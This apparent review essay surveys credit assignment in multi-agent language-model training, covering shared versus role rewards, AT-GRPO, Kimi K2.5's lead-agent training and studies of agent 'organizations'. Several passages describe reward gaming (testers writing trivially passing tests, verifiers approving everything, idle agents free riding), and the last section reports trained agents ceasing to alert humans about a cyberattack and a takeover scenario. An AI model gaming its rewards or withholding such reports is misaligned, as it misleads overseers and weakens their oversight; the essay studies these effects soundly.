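A language-model agent has no effort to avoid, unlike a free rider in a firm, but a shared reward can still reinforce idleness by accident. Suppose one agent solves 80% of problems alone, and a second agent raises this to 82% when it takes part. If the second agent says nothing useful and the team succeeds anyway, training makes that behaviour more likely. It would take about 3,100 attempts with the second agent taking part, and as many without, before the difference in success rates was twice its standard error. If the second agent instead confused the first and lowered success to 78%, a shared reward would rightly favour idleness.

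*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) measures idleness in ReMA, a system with a meta-thinking agent and a reasoning agent. The researchers suppressed the model's attention to one agent's step and recorded how much the later reasoning changed, with a small change meaning that the step had contributed little. After training, the reasoning agent contributed much less than its partner, a larger gap than in the untrained pair. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies improved performance by only 0.6 points, and the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The experiment varied the training and the instructions but not the reward, so it cannot show that a shared reward caused the idleness.

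An idle agent can also go unnoticed because the team does well. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), two agents play the cooking game Overcooked. One loads onions in about 69% of its choices, while the other waits about 72% of the time, and they never hand anything to each other. The pair still earns a high reward because each cook can reach everything in that kitchen. A high team score therefore doesn't prove cooperation, though this is weak evidence of free riding, since a second cook may have little to add there.

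Output per agent also fell as Avalon's organizations grew. In long tasks, lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The ratio was 3.9 in open-ended tasks and 1.9 in tasks with a fixed specification. Both kinds of task used a shared reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A fixed specification probably leaves less for extra agents to write. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, and these ratios leave out the chief executive's work.

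### Role rewards and mixtures

*MarsRL* (2025) describes a sequence of roles that shows why a designer might want separate rewards. A solver proposes a solution, a verifier reports errors in it, and a corrector revises the solution. Suppose the solution is right, the verifier reports an error that isn't there, and the corrector ignores the report. The final answer is still right, so a single reward based on the outcome would reward the verifier for a false report.

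The designer could instead reward the verifier whenever its verdict is correct. But if 90% of solutions are right, a verifier that approves everything earns 90% of the possible reward and never finds an error. The designer would have to give extra weight to errors found and decide how much.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, combined both kinds of reward:

agent's reward = α × team reward + role reward

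In Zhao and colleagues' coding task, one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, and both revise their work for up to four turns. The team reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's role reward is also its program's pass rate, while the tester's role reward is the share of its own tests that a correct reference program passes. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 and did not tune it.

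The tester could game its role reward by writing tests that every program passes, which earn full marks but never reveal a bug. Trained teams of the larger model scored 33.1% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, up from 28.0% for untrained teams. If testers did start writing easier tests, other improvements outweighed the harm.

The coding results are little help in deciding how to weight a mixture, because α probably has no effect there. For the coder, the team reward and the role reward seem to measure the same thing, so a larger α only multiplies the total, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that change. For the tester, the published algorithm scores alternative sets of tests before the coder has responded to them. The program is therefore the same for every alternative, and so is the team reward. Subtracting the average removes the team reward, so the tester is in effect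 trained on its role reward alone.

Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO, differs from ordinary GRPO mainly in which attempts it compares. Ordinary GRPO compares attempts that start from the same prompt, but teams' histories soon diverge. By the second turn, one tester has received good code and another bad code, so a difference in their rewards may be due to the coder. AT-GRPO compares four replies by the same agent at the same turn, all to the same history. The other agents' earlier actions are the same for all four replies, so their effect cancels out, much as it does in a difference reward.

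The table shows the percentage of problems solved in three tasks: planning a route across a grid, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), and CodeContests (a set of programming problems). The small model has 1.7 billion parameters and the larger one has 8 billion.

| System | Route planning, small model | Sokoban, larger model | CodeContests, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 5.0 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
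| One agent, GRPO | 11.0 | 14.0 | 12.1 |
| Team, untrained | 10.0 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| Team, GRPO | 82.0 | 30.0 | 10.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO with a shared model | 96.0 | 96.0 | 18.1 |

In Sokoban, teams solved three times as many puzzles with AT-GRPO as with ordinary GRPO. In CodeContests, the team did worse after training with ordinary GRPO than with no training. A trained team may therefore perform poorly because its attempts were compared unfairly, even if the reward is sound.

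AT-GRPO has the same weakness as the simulated firms. After each comparison, the team continues with the reply that has the highest immediate reward, so the method discards any reply that becomes valuable only after the partner adapts to it, as A's switch does in Case 1.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the role rewards the same and changed only whether the agents trained together. On route planning, two agents trained separately solved 11.0% and 14.5% of problems individually and 16.0% as a team. Agents trained together solved 96.0%, but 6.0% after the researchers swapped their roles. Most of this team's success came from learning to work with a particular partner, which changing the rewards alone would not have provided.

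### Credit for individual contributions

Other mixtures also reward each agent's estimated contribution. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for accuracy, a Shapley-based reward for each agent's contribution and a reward for using tools well. The contribution reward addresses the verifier's false alarm, since a report that did not improve the answer should earn little. But the verifier would still receive the shared reward.

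Designers can also keep a single outcome and estimate the value of each message. Agents that cooperate through shared text leave a record of everything they read and write. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this record to return to the moment before a message, let the agent write something else and rerun the rest of the task. If the team succeeds in eight of ten runs after the original message and in five of ten after the alternatives, the message was worth about 0.3. The method works only if the program can restore the situation exactly, which it can't do once an agent has e-mailed a customer.

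The reruns take a lot of computation, since a task with 50 messages and ten reruns per message needs 500 partial runs to assign credit once. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* reduces this computation by building its comparisons largely from attempts the program has already generated. Its stated purpose is to prevent free riding. It also warns against using QMIX to divide a team's result, because the same message can help in one context and harm in another.

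*COSAC* comes closer than most of this work to changing only the reward. It keeps one shared outcome and compares its credit rule with three others, first in small problems where the researchers know the right credit exactly, and then in teams that answer science questions or write code. This comparison can show which rule helps a team learn faster from a shared outcome, but not how the same team would do if each agent's reward depended only on its own work.

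### Training only the lead agent

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI, describes a system that avoids dividing credit among subagents by training only the lead agent. The lead learns when to create subagents and what to ask of them, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The report explains that a final answer can be correct even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Training treats the subagents' replies as part of the lead's environment, like search results.

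The lead's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the lead for creating subagents, because without it the lead tended to do everything itself. Kimi's website calls this "serial collapse" and describes it as a common failure. With that reward, however, the lead created many subagents without dividing the task usefully, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term measures the quality of the final result.

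A lead could still game that term by assigning many trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end of training, only the final result counted. This resembles Rivkin and Siggelkow's advice to let a firm search widely at first and later hold units accountable for the whole.

Moonshot also limits *critical steps*, which are the lead's steps plus those of the longest-running subagent in each parallel stage. If the lead takes one step and then gives three subagents ten steps of work each, the stage has 11 critical steps. If the same work is split into 4, 6 and 20 steps, it has 21. The limit favours dividing the work evenly, and extra subagents help meet it only if they shorten the longest part.

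On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts, the team scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%. The team reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts, the team scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the team's advantage on BrowseComp may come from each subagent having its own memory.

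These comparisons test teams against single agents and do not compare different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, also notes that the company has disclosed too little for others to reproduce the training.

Fixed subagents make learning more stable, but they can't adapt to the lead. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) tested how much this matters, using a method called M-GRPO and three benchmarks of research and web search (GAIA, XBench and WebWalkerQA). Training the lead and its subagents together gave better results than training the lead alone, which gave better results than a single agent.

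*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO as estimating each agent's contribution by comparing teams with different members, then using ordinary GRPO within each agent's own work. M-GRPO's result is evidence against keeping subagents fixed when a designer can assign credit reasonably well. The experiment did not combine joint training with a crude reward, so it does not refute Moonshot's view that joint training is unstable when credit is unclear.

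### Speed and accuracy in coupled tasks

A team produces more text than a single agent, so it may score higher because of the extra work rather than the division of labour. To control for this, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent continue until it had written as much as the organization. They also had eight agents attempt the task separately before a ninth run of the model chose the best answer. The table shows percentage scores for all four arrangements, with up to eight specialists in the organization.

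| Task | One agent | One agent, as much text | Eight separate attempts | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
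| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

Where the organization beat a single agent, extra text alone produced about four-fifths of the gain. The organization had a clearer advantage in speed. On average, it took about a third as long as a single agent writing as much text, and just over half as long as the eight separate attempts. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from logs, assuming a fixed writing speed, so differences in server load do not affect them.

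Organizations did best on work that agents could divide and then combine, such as professional tasks and research reports. They did worse on software, where agents edit the same files and one change can break another. On SWE-Bench Pro, the organization took 46 minutes and solved 23.5% of the tasks, while the single agent that wrote as much took 187 minutes and solved 29.4%. The organization's lower accuracy is consistent with the idea that coupled parts fit together less well when agents work on them in parallel.

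The evidence on software is limited, though. The SWE-Bench Pro scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 51, so the gap between 23.5% and 29.4% would be only three tasks. An organization with at most two specialists solved 35.3%, more than any arrangement in the table. A small team may therefore suit coupled work better than a single agent.

Agents also need time to organize themselves. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, a single agent led for about the first 24 minutes. Organizations with two or four hires then overtook it and finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. An organization with eight hires finished at 18.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that coordination losses can offset a larger team's gains from parallel work.

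*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with teams more systematically. It covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from three companies, and keeps tools, instructions and computing power the same. The agents in a team work independently, under a central agent, as equals or in a combination of these. Performance fell when the form of coordination did not suit the structure of the task. Zarov and colleagues report that, in this study, coordination also helped less as the single agent became stronger. The study does not address how to reward agents.

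Larger teams can also use more computation per agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developed web applications, and each processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent processed more text, so the total rose faster than team size. The amount of text processed doesn't show whether the finished applications worked.

### Failures that do not come from the reward

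Many teams of language-model agents run on models that never trained as a team, so a team reward can't explain their failures. Zarov and colleagues describe an analysis in which Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of such teams and sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Zarov and colleagues also describe a project by Nicholas Carlini in which 16 agents worked in parallel until they all hit the same bug, after which extra agents no longer helped.

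A new reward would not have fixed Carlini's project unless the models were trained on it. The agents needed a way to divide the work on the bug or leave it to one of them, and training can teach this. On the software tasks, the share of Avalon's organizations that assigned a component to each agent fell from 71% to 36% over training, while more had one agent build the program and others test and review it. This keeps the most tightly coupled decisions with one agent, as a correct decomposition would. The agents shared a reward throughout, so the change came from learning under that reward rather than from switching rewards.

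### Parallels with firms

Zarov and colleagues tested predictions from the economics of organizations. If all n agents talk to one another, the share of time they spend on coordination should be c(n − 1), where c is the share that one channel takes. If they communicate through a reporting tree, it should be 2c(n − 1)/n, which levels off as the organization grows. The measured share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. With c at 12%, the predicted share for eight specialists is 96% under full communication and 21% under a tree, so the tree prediction is much closer to the measured share.

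During training, chief executives in the software tasks also hired more lead engineers, whose share of hires rose from about 1% to 11%. In 78% of teams, the other agents contacted the lead more than anyone else. Theories of the firm as a communication network predict such a hub. But these leads also did more of the building than anyone else, unlike the managers Radner's model predicts, who mainly summarize their subordinates' work.

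Even these results may partly reflect imitation of human companies, because the researchers gave every organization a chief executive and the model had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about companies. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The parallel between firm-wide rewards for managers and shared rewards for agents remains an analogy, because these tests concern structure and did not vary the reward. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) similarly proposes using the growth of firms to guide the addition of agents. Such comparisons can suggest experiments, but a firm has to pay its managers' bonuses and compensate them for effort, while a designer of agents does neither.

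### Behaviour outside the shared reward

Training on a shared reward did not make Avalon's agents cooperative in every setting. In a public goods game, where each agent can keep tokens or contribute them to the group, average contributions peaked at 81% midway through training, fell to 31% and ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

In another game, eight agents could each take a guaranteed payoff or join a hunt that paid more but needed at least six of them. The share that joined the hunt fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but their reasoning did not become more selfish. Units stuck at a local peak under firm-wide rewards face a similar problem.

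Zarov and colleagues also placed agents in situations where they should have alerted a human. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts but reported them less often as training went on. When other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, at least one agent told the responsible team in 77% of early runs and in none of the final ones. Reports also almost disappeared in a scenario about taking control from humans. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, reports fell and then partly recovered.

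The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments do not isolate the cause. If they are right, an organization-wide reward has the same problem as an own-unit reward, because it leaves out people outside the organization just as an own-unit reward leaves out other units.
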